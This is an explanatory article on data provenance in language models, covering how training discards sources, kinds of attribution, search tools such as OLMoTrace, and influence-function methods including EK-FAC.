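# Data provenance in AI models: tracing outputs to training data, and whether models should know their sources

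## What would it mean for a model to know its sources?

Data provenance is where a piece of data came from and what people have done to it since. Engineers track it for medical records, sensor networks and scientific datasets. The term also applies to trained AI models. A language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, can give the diameter of the moon or draft a passable legal letter because its training data contained text of that sort. The provenance of its answer is whatever part of the training data the answer came from. Models normally keep no record of this. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's parameters do not link back to the training data by default, and that the major developers also keep the origins of their data secret.

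### How training discards the source

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its output is a probability for every token that might come next. The function depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Kimi K2, a large model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion of them.

Most of the learning happens in pretraining. The training program takes a stretch of text, runs the model on it, and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that in fact came next. It then computes the gradient, which gives for each parameter the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Moving every parameter a little way against the gradient lowers the loss on that text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*,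 write one such step as

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^{t} - \eta_t \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \theta^{t})$$

Here θ stands for all the parameters, *t* counts the steps, *z* is the training example, 𝓛 is the loss on it, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over an enormous body of text. FineWeb, for example, is a public dataset of filtered web pages that contains as many as 15 trillion tokens.

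Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses, or on rewards derived from human preferences. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that fine-tuning changes the same weights that encode the knowledge from pretraining, rather than adding a detachable filter. Facts and habits from both stages therefore end up in one set of numbers.

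Information about sources is lost during training because the update rule adds each document's contribution to the parameters, and the model contains only the running total. If one page raises a weight by 0.003 and another raises it by 0.002, the weight ends up 0.005 higher, just as it would after steps of 0.001 and 0.004, so nobody can recover the two pages from the sum. The size of a step also depends on what came earlier in training. Once the model predicts a fact well, the loss on further statements of it is low, and those statements barely move the weights. The loss rewards tracking a source only where a web address or an author's name is part of the text to be predicted. A developer can log which documents went into which step, but that log is not part of the model. Lin describes the knowledge in the weights as a lossy, biased compression of the training data.

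Some assistants show sources by searching the web and linking to pages. Lin divides a model's memory into three kinds. Parametric memory is the information in the weights, and this is where the hard problem of provenance lies. Contextual memory is the text in the model's current input. External memory is whatever the surrounding product stores, such as documents and user profiles, and can insert into that input. A page that the assistant has just looked up reaches the model through its context, so a link to that page doesn't show what the weights already held.

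### Four things called provenance

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user asks for the diameter of the moon and the model answers "3,475 kilometers". Suppose that the training data contains an encyclopedia entry that states this figure, a school worksheet that repeats it, and a long collection of quiz questions with short numerical answers, none of them about the moon. Suppose also that a space agency's fact sheet gives the figure, but the developer's crawler never reached it. Which of these is the source of the answer?

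One reading of the question is about causal influence: how would the output change if some of the training data were missing? The basic measure is the leave-one-out effect. Delete one example, train the model again from the beginning, and compare. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, set it out formally. Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over all the training examples, and let θ̂₋z be the parameters that minimise it once example *z* is gone. For any quantity *f* that depends on the model, the leave-one-out effect of *z* is

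$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta)$$

If *f* is the loss on the moon answer, a positive result means the answer became less likely without *z*, so *z* helped produce it. Retraining a large model once for every document would take too much compute, so researchers developed influence functions, formulas that use gradients to estimate the effect.

If we delete the encyclopedia entry, the model still learns the figure from the worksheet, so the effect is close to zero. The same happens if we delete only the worksheet. Neither document seems to have mattered, although a model trained without both might not have learned the figure at all. The leave-one-out effect measures what one document adds when all the others are present, which is narrower than where the model learned something. The quiz collection could even score higher than the encyclopedia, because without it the model might answer in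 a long sentence, and the bare words "3,475 kilometers" would become less probable.

Whether that should count depends on what one compares. Worledge and colleagues distinguish a change in the loss from a change in the output's meaning. Under the test of meaning, a document contributed if the model retrained without it answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it answers "3,475,000 meters", which is the same claim in other units. The quiz collection would count only under the test of loss. Existing methods use loss, and they urge researchers to work on the test of meaning.

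Textual support is a different relation. A document supports an output if it states or entails that output, whether word for word, in paraphrase, or by inference. For example, a table giving the moon's radius as 1,737.5 kilometers would support the answer without containing it. The agency's fact sheet supports the answer even though the model never trained on it. Because support holds between two texts, the same documents would support the same answer from any other model.

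The dataset record is the developer's documentation of what went into training, where it came from and under what terms. In the moon case, a complete record would list the encyclopedia, the worksheet and the quiz collection. It would show which documents could have influenced the answer, but not which ones did. Records also go out of date because, as Hohensinner and colleagues note, people edit data sources over time and earlier versions can become inaccessible.

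Last, the user can ask the model. Suppose the reply is that the figure comes from the space agency. This is likely, because many web pages credit such figures to space agencies, and a model generates likely text. The agency does publish the figure, so a user who checked would find support for the reply, but it would still be wrong about how the model came by the figure. Researchers have tried to make such self-reports accurate by training models on source tags, which are identifiers tied to the contents of particular documents.

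| Document | Leave-one-out effect (on loss) | Supports the answer? | In the dataset record? | Named by the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entry | Near zero | Yes | Yes | No |
| School worksheet | Near zero | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quiz collection | Positive | No | Yes | No |
| Agency fact sheet | None | Yes | No | Yes |

The example was constructed so that the four differ, but they will often coincide. If only one page in the training data had given the figure, that page would probably have both supported the answer and had a large effect on it. But a tool that measures one of the four does not necessarily measure the others, and researchers have not always kept them separate. Worledge and colleagues wrote their paper partly because two research communities were using the word "attribution" for unrelated techniques. They call the search for supporting documents corroborative attribution,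 and the search for influential training examples contributive attribution.

Some uses need both kinds of source. A lawyer with a machine-drafted document wants corroborative sources, which need not have been in the training data, to show that it complies with local law. The lawyer may also want contributive sources to see whose documents the draft borrows from. If the model had answered "3,745 kilometers", a corroborative search could show that no reliable reference agrees, but it would not explain the mistake or give the developer anything to fix.

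### How people remember sources

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in human memory. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, set out a framework for how people judge where their memories come from. Johnson and Mitchell explain its basic idea in an encyclopedia entry of the same title: a memory typically carries no label giving its source, so people infer the source from the memory's features. Memories of real events tend to contain more sights, sounds and places than memories of imagined ones, which tend to contain more traces of the effort of thinking. *Monitoring what is real*, a 2017 paper on such judgments, gives the example of someone who remembers a news story with sound but no pictures and so infers that it came from the radio. These judgments are mostly quick guesses, though people reason more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences.

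The guesses can fail even when a person remembers the fact. In *Retrieval without Recollection*, Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan (1984) tested eight patients with severe memory disorders. Two experimenters asked them questions about invented facts, such as what job Bob Hope's father had, and told them the answers (fireman). After one or four further questions, one of the experimenters repeated the question. Because the facts were invented, a patient who knew the answer could only have learned it from the experimenters. Yet on nearly 40% of the trials in which patients retrieved the answer, they did not remember that either experimenter had told them. Schacter and colleagues call this source amnesia. People with normal memory rarely made that error when their recall of the facts was no better than the patients', but they often named the wrong experimenter, a milder failure called source forgetting.

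Healthy people can forget very quickly where a piece of information came from. In *Rapid source forgetting across modalities*, Delooze, Guitard and colleagues (2024) had young adults judge whether a colour word and a patch of colour, shown a fraction of a second apart, matched. After 48 trials, the participants got a surprise question about which colour the patch had been. In an earlier study by Chen and colleagues with the same design, people who had seen the patch second were as likely to pick the colour the word named as the patch's actual colour. They remembered both colours but not which was which. Delooze and colleagues replicated the effect and found it for words too.

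A model that gives a correct fact and a wrong source resembles one of Schacter's patients only superficially. Human source monitoring relies on details of the original occasion, such as a voice or a room, and training leaves a model with no memory of an occasion. *Cognitive Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model retains no record of the specific data used in its training. At most it could infer a source from the content, as a reader might guess from the tone of a sentence that it comes from an encyclopedia. "Amnesia" is therefore a slightly misleading word for a model's condition, since ordinary training never gave it the kind of memory the patients were missing.

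*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) adapted the human test for language models, which had to judge whether a word in a conversation had come from outside or from the model itself. The models had no trouble with their own words, which were still in the input when they were asked. On words from outside, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 was right every time in one version of the test, while the much smaller Gemma 3 12B did no better than chance. In Lin's terms, the test measures contextual memory, so a model could score perfectly without knowing which documents it was trained on.

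Unlike most claims about where a person learned something, claims about a model's sources can in principle be tested by experiment. A developer who has kept the training data can, at least for a small model, repeat the training without a particular document and see what changes.

### Provenance as an alignment property

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Calling provenance an alignment property means claiming that people could better correct, audit or rightly trust a model if they knew its sources. A developer who found a harmful habit could trace it to the training data and leave that data out of the next model. An auditor could check whether a model's advice about a drug rests on clinical evidence or marketing copy. A user could rely on an answer as much as its source deserves. Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Model Sourcing* that linking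 outputs to training samples would help people diagnose bias, reduce fabricated answers and pay creators fairly. Barez and colleagues include training data attribution in their survey of interpretability for AI safety, but warn that current methods remain limited at scale.

Knowing a model's sources could mean that the developer knows them or that the model itself does. The developer could keep a record of the dataset and run attribution tools on the model from outside, which would require no new ability from the model. For the model itself to know, it would have to learn during training to associate information with its source, and then report that source accurately when asked. Either kind of knowledge could exist without the other. For example, a developer with perfect records might still sell a model that names the wrong sources to its users. Hohensinner and colleagues observe that outside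 researchers can investigate where a model stores knowledge from particular data only if the developer fully discloses both the model's parameters and its training sources.

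## Can a source be found by searching the training data?

The simplest way to trace an output is to search the training data for documents that resemble it. This requires the output and a copy of the training data, but usually not the model. The search only compares texts, so any claim about what influenced the model is a further inference.

### Keyword search and embedding search

Keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with a query. BM25, the standard formula, gives a document *d* this score for a query *q*:

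$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{w\in q}\mathrm{IDF}(w)\cdot\frac{f(w,d)\,(k+1)}{f(w,d)+k\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\bar{L}}\right)}$$

Here *f*(*w*, *d*) is the number of times the word *w* occurs in the document *d*, and IDF (inverse document frequency) is a weight that is large for words found in few documents. The fraction grows each time a word is repeated, but levels off. It is smaller when the document's length |*d*| is above the average L̄. The constants *k* and *b* set the strength of these two effects.

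For the query "The diameter of the moon is 3,475 kilometers", BM25 gives almost no weight to "the" and a great deal to "3,475". It ignores word order and synonyms. A table entry reading "lunar radius (km): 1,737.5" supports this statement but would score zero because it shares no words with the query.

Embedding search can find such entries. A neural network called an encoder turns each document into a vector (a list of numbers), and it is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The search program computes these vectors in advance, then returns the documents whose vectors are closest in angle to the query's. But one vector has to summarise a whole passage, so it may capture little more than the topic. In its comparison of search methods, *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) credits embedding search with only coarse topic similarity.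 For example, a page about the diameter of Mars might rank close to one about the moon.

### Exact matching over trillions of tokens

A third option is to search the training data for the output's exact words. Reading trillions of tokens for every query would take too long, so the program sorts the corpus beforehand. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) is a search engine that does this with a data structure called a suffix array.

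They illustrate it with the string "aabaca". A suffix is everything from some position to the end, so this string has six of them. In alphabetical order they are "a", "aabaca", "abaca", "aca", "baca" and "ca". The suffix array stores only their starting positions, which are 5, 0, 1, 3, 2 and 4, counting from zero. Every occurrence of a phrase is the beginning of some suffix, and sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. The four that begin with "a" come first, so "a" occurs four times. To find a block like this, the program looks at the middle of the list, checks which half the phrase belongs in, and repeats. For a trillion tokens this takes about 40 steps.

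Infini-gram does the same with tokens instead of letters. Its index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its position. Liu and colleagues indexed four public corpora with a total of 5 trillion tokens. In one of them, which has 1.4 trillion tokens, Infini-gram counted the occurrences of a phrase of any length in under 20 milliseconds on average.

### How OLMoTrace works

OLMoTrace is a tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that runs on an extended version of infini-gram. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe it as the first system to trace a model's outputs to its full training data in real time. A user reads a model's response and sees some phrases highlighted, next to training documents that contain them word for word. The tool goes through five steps:

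1. For each position in the response, it finds the longest stretch of text starting there that also occurs in the training data. It discards stretches that lie inside longer ones, run past the end of a sentence or line, or cut a word in half.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps those with the lowest products, which tend to be long and to contain unusual words. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the response, so a response of 458 tokens leaves 23 stretches.
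3. For each of these it retrieves up to ten documents, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and snippets that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by BM25, with the user's prompt and the response together as the query, and colours the highlights by relevance.

Trying every possible length would make the first step slow, so the program searches for the whole rest of the response at once. That text is almost never in the corpus, but the search still ends at the place in the sorted list where it would have been. One of the two neighbouring entries must have the longest matching beginning, so one lookup per position is enough.

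In a test on 98 conversations with responses averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds on a machine without graphics processors. A language model rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant. At launch the tool covered three models. HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace* lists them as OLMo 2 32B Instruct, OLMo 2 13B Instruct and OLMoE 1B 7B Instruct. For the largest, the tool searches data from pretraining through fine-tuning, a total of 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Ai2 added its Olmo 3 models in November 2025.

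### What a match says about cause

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair," and OLMoTrace found those exact words in the training data. The user could open one of the ten retrieved documents, see the web address it came from, and judge whether to trust it. The match shows that the model trained on a page with that wording, but not that the page affected the output. Nine other retrieved documents had the same words, so the page's leave-one-out effect could be close to zero, as in the moon example. A match also doesn't guarantee textual support, since a page might quote a sentence to deny it. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as citations for it. Ai2's announcement of Olmo 3 was less careful and told users that they could see why the model does what it does.

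In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes testing OLMoTrace on a conference bio that the model wrote about him. The bio wrongly stated that he had co-founded a company and worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace's matches did not explain either mistake. The phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" matched a document about a different person, and none of the other documents he saw had anything to do with him.

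Matches like this are typical of ordinary text. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) applied their own version of OLMoTrace's matching procedure to three models with public training data. When they prompted the models with everyday sentences, the longest match in each output averaged 13 to 18 tokens, or roughly a dozen English words. It averaged 25 to 32 tokens when they prompted with the opening of a training document, which encourages a model to recite the rest.

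Retraining a model without a passage tests more directly whether that passage caused the output. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages from the training data that a model could complete word for word when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy of these passages and retrained the models from scratch, but the new models could still complete up to 40% of them. For every one of these passages they looked up, the researchers found near-duplicates still in the training data. When they deleted any text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a passage, the retrained models could still complete about 1% of the passages, and more of these were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

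So the exact copies mattered as a group, since the model lost most of the passages once the copies were removed. But for a large minority, a search would have found a perfect match that the model didn't need. The same researchers also showed that a model can learn a text that exact search would miss. They made many copies of a recent post and replaced about half the tokens in each with random ones, in different places each time. After fine-tuning on these copies, a model with only half a billion parameters could recite the original.

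### Finding the documents that state a fact

If exact wording is a poor guide to where a model learned something, one can instead look for documents that express the same fact. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) ran the first quantitative test of this approach. They fine-tuned the language model mT5 on sentences from Wikipedia summaries, using a dataset in which other researchers had labelled each sentence with the facts it expresses. They then picked facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, and tested how well different methods could find the sentences that stated them.

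TracIn, the gradient method, scores a training example by how closely its gradient matches the query's. An embedding method compares the model's internal representations of the two. BM25 does not use the model. The researchers measured mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if a correct sentence always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. BM25 scored 77.6, and the best model-based result, from combining TracIn with embeddings, was 67.7. Both placed roughly 61% of the correct sentences in the top ten. The comparison favoured the model-based methods, because they had to rank only a few hundred candidates that were certain to include all the correct ones.

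But the test counted a sentence as correct if it stated the fact, which favored BM25 because it searches for matching words. mT5 had also seen all of Wikipedia during pretraining, and may have partly learned some of the facts there. To remove both advantages, Akyürek and colleagues invented facts about entities with several interchangeable names, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV". On these facts, 99.5% of TracIn's top ten results were correct, compared with 52% of BM25's. Keyword search won the first test largely because the question and the source used the same words. It also struggles when an output contains few words to search for. When *DebugLM* (2026) used BM25 to trace responses to the dataset they came from, BM25 got none right on one dataset with short answers.

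In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tried to make such shortcuts harder to use. Their benchmark, FakeWiki, consists of 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles, written by language models, about people, places and things that don't exist. They took nine models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, trained them further on the articles and variants of them, then asked questions that had not been in the training text. For each answer, a tracing method had to rank the documents that might have supplied it. The candidates included paraphrases, which counted as correct, and decoys that kept an article's topic, name and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts needed for the answer.

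The researchers compared eleven search baselines with a small neural network that ranks sources using the text, the target model's internal activations, or both. They trained the network on 80% of the articles, with decoys among the wrong answers, and tested it on the rest. The table shows Recall@10, the percentage of queries for which a correct document appeared in the top ten, averaged over the nine models.

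| Form of the question | Best search baseline | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| Obfuscated (many words swapped for unrelated ones, with a key) | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Inside a role-play scenario | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 59.2 |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0 | 17.7 |

The baseline figures use whichever of the eleven search methods did best for each model and type of question, so no single method did this well throughout. But BM25 was not among them, and it might have done well on clean questions that contained an invented name. The trained ranker's advantage depended on thousands of answers whose sources the researchers already knew, which the developer of an ordinary model doesn't have. Any faithful paraphrase of an article counted as correct, so a correct result doesn't show which version the model learned from. Li and colleagues caution that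 a high rank is not a definitive claim about cause.

### The limits of search

All of these methods need access to the training data. Barmina and colleagues could not include most open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developers had not published all the data. Where the data is public, indexing it is feasible but takes a lot of storage and processor time. The index for Olmo 3's pretraining data occupies 52 terabytes and took 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours to build. A company with a closed model could run OLMoTrace on its private data, but outsiders could not check the results.

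Finding paraphrased text is a partly solved problem. In program code, renaming one variable breaks an exact match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses embedding search to pick 100 candidates, then ranks them by the short runs of characters they share with the output. In a test on 100,000 snippets with randomly renamed variables, this was up to 5.4% better than comparing characters alone, for fragments of 60 tokens or more. For ordinary prose, Yoneda and colleagues' SoftMatcha 2 allows words to be replaced, added or dropped, and still searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds. It stays fast by building up variants of the query word by word and abandoning any that never occur in the corpus. However, looser matching also returns text that states different facts. SoftMatcha 2 gives "gold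 medal" and "bronze medals" a similarity of about 0.62, although the difference is crucial to someone checking who won a race.

A fact is harder to trace by searching when the model has inferred it from several documents. Akyürek and colleagues point out that a model could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a page that says only that he was born in Honolulu. It might have learned that Honolulu is in Hawaii from any of thousands of pages about Hawaii, so there may be no single source document to find. Gurioli and colleagues similarly limit their tool to copies and renamed copies, because looser resemblance may come from a generalisation over many sources.

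Searching the training data helps least when the question is about a model's behaviour or style. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgments by OLMo 2 32B. Of the tokens that matched the training data, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation, and only about 1% in the decision itself. The decision's share was bound to be small, since a decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning before it. But even a perfect match for the word "wrong" would not explain why the model chose it. A model may also have learned to flatter its users from thousands of fine-tuning conversations that share no distinctive phrase. Searching for the words of one flattering reply would find other texts that contain them, but those texts may not have contributed to the habit.

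## How do influence functions estimate the effect of a training example?

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from the finished model and its training data, whereas a search only compares texts. Frank Hampel described the idea in a 1974 paper in robust statistics, the study of how far a few unusual data points can distort an estimate. Statisticians later used it for regressions, often on very small datasets. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to modern machine learning.

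### Deriving the formula

The derivation starts with a gentler change than deletion: give one example *z* slightly more weight. Let *L*(*z*, θ) be the loss on *z* of a model with parameters θ, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise L̄(θ), the average loss over all *n* training examples. With an extra weight ε on *z*, the best parameters become

$$\hat\theta_{\epsilon}=\arg\min_{\theta}\big[\bar{L}(\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)\big]$$

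At a minimum the gradient is zero. The average loss already has zero gradient at θ̂, so the extra term leaves a gradient of ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂), and the parameters must shift by some small Δ to cancel it. A shift of Δ changes the gradient of the average loss by about *H*Δ, where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around θ̂. Setting the sum of the two to zero gives

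$$\Delta\approx-\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Every example starts with a weight of 1/*n*, so deleting *z* means setting ε to −1/*n*. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the loss on a query *q* then gives the estimated change in that loss, which is an estimate of the leave-one-out effect:

$$L(q,\hat\theta_{-z})-L(q,\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

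The training gradient, ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂), is large when the model still predicts *z* badly, so poorly predicted examples tend to have more influence. The query gradient measures how sensitive the query's loss is to each parameter. The inverse Hessian converts the training gradient into a change in the parameters. The parameters move only slightly in directions where the loss curves sharply, because a small change cancels the extra gradient, and much further where the loss is nearly flat. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training examples to the removal of *z*.

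As with the leave-one-out effect, a positive result means *z* helped. Not every paper uses this sign convention. Koh and Liang report the effect of adding weight to an example, so helpful examples get negative scores. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses the sign, so a positive score again means the model would lose confidence without the example.

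Leaving out the Hessian would reduce the formula to a comparison of two gradients, which takes much less computation. Koh and Liang tried this with a simple model that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every 7 in the training data appeared to help the model recognise a new 7, and every 1 appeared to hurt. The full formula showed that many of the training 7s were harmful.

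Koh and Liang also compared the estimates with real retraining. For a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) trained on 55,000 images of digits, the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. In another test, they took the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients, removed most of the children who had not returned to hospital, and trained a model on the rest to predict who would return. Only four children were left, three of whom had returned, and the model misjudged many children in the test data. When Koh and Liang computed influences for one of these mistakes, each of the four children had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient. Inspecting the model's coefficients had not revealed the problem.

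### A worked example

Suppose a simple model has one parameter, θ, and always predicts that value. We fit it to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 by least squares, with a loss of ½(*x* − θ)² on each number *x*. The best fit is the mean, 4. We want to know how it would change if we removed the 10.

The gradient of the loss on 10 is θ − 10, which is −6 at θ = 4. The second derivative of each loss is 1, so the Hessian of the average loss is also 1. Adding weight ε to the 10 therefore moves the fit by about 6ε. Removing the 10 corresponds to ε = −¼, which shifts the fit by −1.5 to an estimated 2.5. Refitting to 1, 2 and 3 gives their mean, 2, so the influence estimate is 0.5 too high.

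The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of the loss before the removal. The 10 contributed a quarter of that curvature, so without it the Hessian is ¾, and the correct shift is −1.5 divided by ¾, which is −2. The derivation missed this change in curvature because we dropped the term ε∇²*L*(*z*, θ̂)Δ, assuming that ε and Δ were both small. With four data points, ε is not small. In this model the true shift is always *n*/(*n* − 1) times the estimate, so with a million data points the error would be one part in a million.

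Estimating how the shift changes the loss on a query adds a second approximation, because the formula treats the loss as a straight line when it is a curve. For the query 5, the loss rises from 0.5 to 4.5 when θ falls from 4 to 2, an increase of 4. The formula gives ¼ × (−1) × (−6) = 1.5. This correctly indicates that training on the 10 lowered the loss on the 5, but underestimates by how much.

The errors grow when we remove several examples at once. Adding up the separate estimates for the 3 and the 10 gives a shift of −1.25, but removing both actually moves the mean from 4 to 1.5, twice the estimated shift. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) reports that in practice, too, summed influences usually underestimate the effect of removing a group. So for a fact that a model learned from several pages, like the moon's diameter, adding up the pages' scores would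 probably understate what they contributed together.

### Why neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumed that the loss had only one minimum, that training had reached it, and that the Hessian had an inverse. These assumptions usually fail for neural networks. Developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, partly to save compute and partly because further training can make a model worse on new data. The gradient at the final parameters is therefore not zero, and the loss may curve downwards in some directions.

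Large networks also have many sets of parameters that fit the data equally well. Suppose we write the one-parameter model above as θ = *a* + *b*. Any *a* and *b* that add up to 4 are now a best fit, and raising one while lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the loss. The loss therefore has zero curvature in that direction. Inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by that zero, so the Hessian has no inverse (it is singular).

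The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number λ to the curvature in every direction, replacing *H*⁻¹ with (*H* + λ*I*)⁻¹, where *I* is the identity matrix. Damping makes the formula computable but changes what it estimates, because it has the same effect as adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖² for moving away from the trained parameters. In the example of the mean, setting λ to 1 would halve the estimated shift, giving an estimate of 3.25 instead of 2.5. Researchers also tend to replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters near their current values and so never has negative curvature.

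Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) examined how much difference such changes make in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They split the gap between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- The formula describes a model that continues from its trained parameters, while real retraining starts again from random ones and may find a different solution.
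- Damping holds the parameters close to where they were.
- Retraining an unfinished model also changes it in ways that have nothing to do with the missing example.
- The formula replaces a curve with a straight line, as in the example of the mean.
- The software only approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient.

In networks for several tasks, including a small language model, the first three accounted for most of the gap. Only the last two are errors in the ordinary sense. Bae and colleagues therefore defined a quantity that leaves out the first three differences, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If θˢ stands for the final parameters, whether or not training had finished, the PBRF finds the parameters that minimise

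$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(\theta,\theta^{s})-\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^{s}\rVert^{2}$$

The first term uses a Bregman divergence, *D*, to penalise any change in the model's predictions on the training data. The second rewards a higher loss on *z*, and the third penalises movement away from θˢ. Together, they make the PBRF partly forget *z* while changing the finished model as little as possible in other ways.

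Bae and colleagues removed random examples from the handwritten digits used to train networks. The table shows the correlation between the influence estimates and the actual changes in test loss. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
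| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Koh and Liang had found a correlation of 0.86 for a small neural network, but their test was easier. They continued training from the existing parameters and tested the 100 most influential examples rather than random ones, whose effects are probably much smaller.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF rather than the effect of leave-one-out retraining, and that the PBRF is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. This seems right for debugging, but it is less reassuring for tracing where a model learned something. If some documents early in training steered the model towards one solution rather than another, the PBRF could miss their effect, because it only covers models close to the finished one. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues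 (2026), in *Under the Influence*, still list the shift away from leave-one-out retraining among the main theoretical doubts about the method.

### EK-FAC

For a large language model, even the damped formula takes far too much computation to evaluate directly. The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so a model with 52 billion parameters has a Hessian with about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Koh and Liang avoided writing out the matrix by using an iterative method to multiply its inverse by the query gradient. But this method can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and it must be repeated for every query.

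Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, instead used eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or EK-FAC. Other researchers had developed this approximation to speed up training. It works as follows:

1. It treats each layer of the network separately and ignores interactions between layers. Grosse and colleagues also left out the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. They used only the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token individually and contain most of the parameters.
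2. It replaces each layer's curvature matrix with two smaller matrices. For a single token, the gradient for the weight between an input and an output is the value of the input multiplied by the gradient at the output. If these two quantities are statistically independent, the layer's curvature follows from a matrix *A*, which contains the average products of pairs of inputs, and a matrix *S*, which does the same for pairs of output gradients. Multiplying every entry of *A* by every entry of *S* (their Kronecker product) gives the full matrix. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would need a trillion entries in full, but *A* and *S* together have only two million.
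3. It finds the eigenvectors of *A* and *S*. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch. Together, these eigenvectors define a new set of directions for the layer's weights. The approximate curvature has a single number for each direction, so inverting it only requires dividing by those numbers.
4. It corrects the numbers. Plain K-FAC multiplies an eigenvalue of *A* by an eigenvalue of *S*. EK-FAC instead measures the average squared gradient along each direction, using tokens sampled from the model's own predictions.
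5. For each query, it expresses the gradient in the new directions, divides each component by its curvature plus λ, and converts the result back. The dot product of this vector with a training example's gradient is the influence score.

The first four steps are needed only once per model. Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC's scores matched the PBRF about as well as the iterative method's did, and that EK-FAC was far faster for multiple queries. They did not compare the scores with full retraining, which would have taken too much compute.

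### What Grosse and colleagues found

The largest model in earlier work on influence functions had 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues studied four language models from the AI company Anthropic, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For each pair of prompt and response, they looked for 512-token training passages that made the response more likely.

EK-FAC reduces the computation needed for the Hessian but not for the training gradients. Computing a gradient for every passage in the corpus would take as much compute as pretraining the model again, and searching separately for each query would multiply that. One method was to pick the 10,000 passages that scored best on a variant of BM25 and compute influences only for those, but this favours passages that share words with the query and could miss the most interesting cases. For most of their results,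 the researchers instead compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fitted in memory, then computed each training gradient once and compared it with all the query gradients. They scanned at least 10 million passages this way, only a fraction of the corpus.

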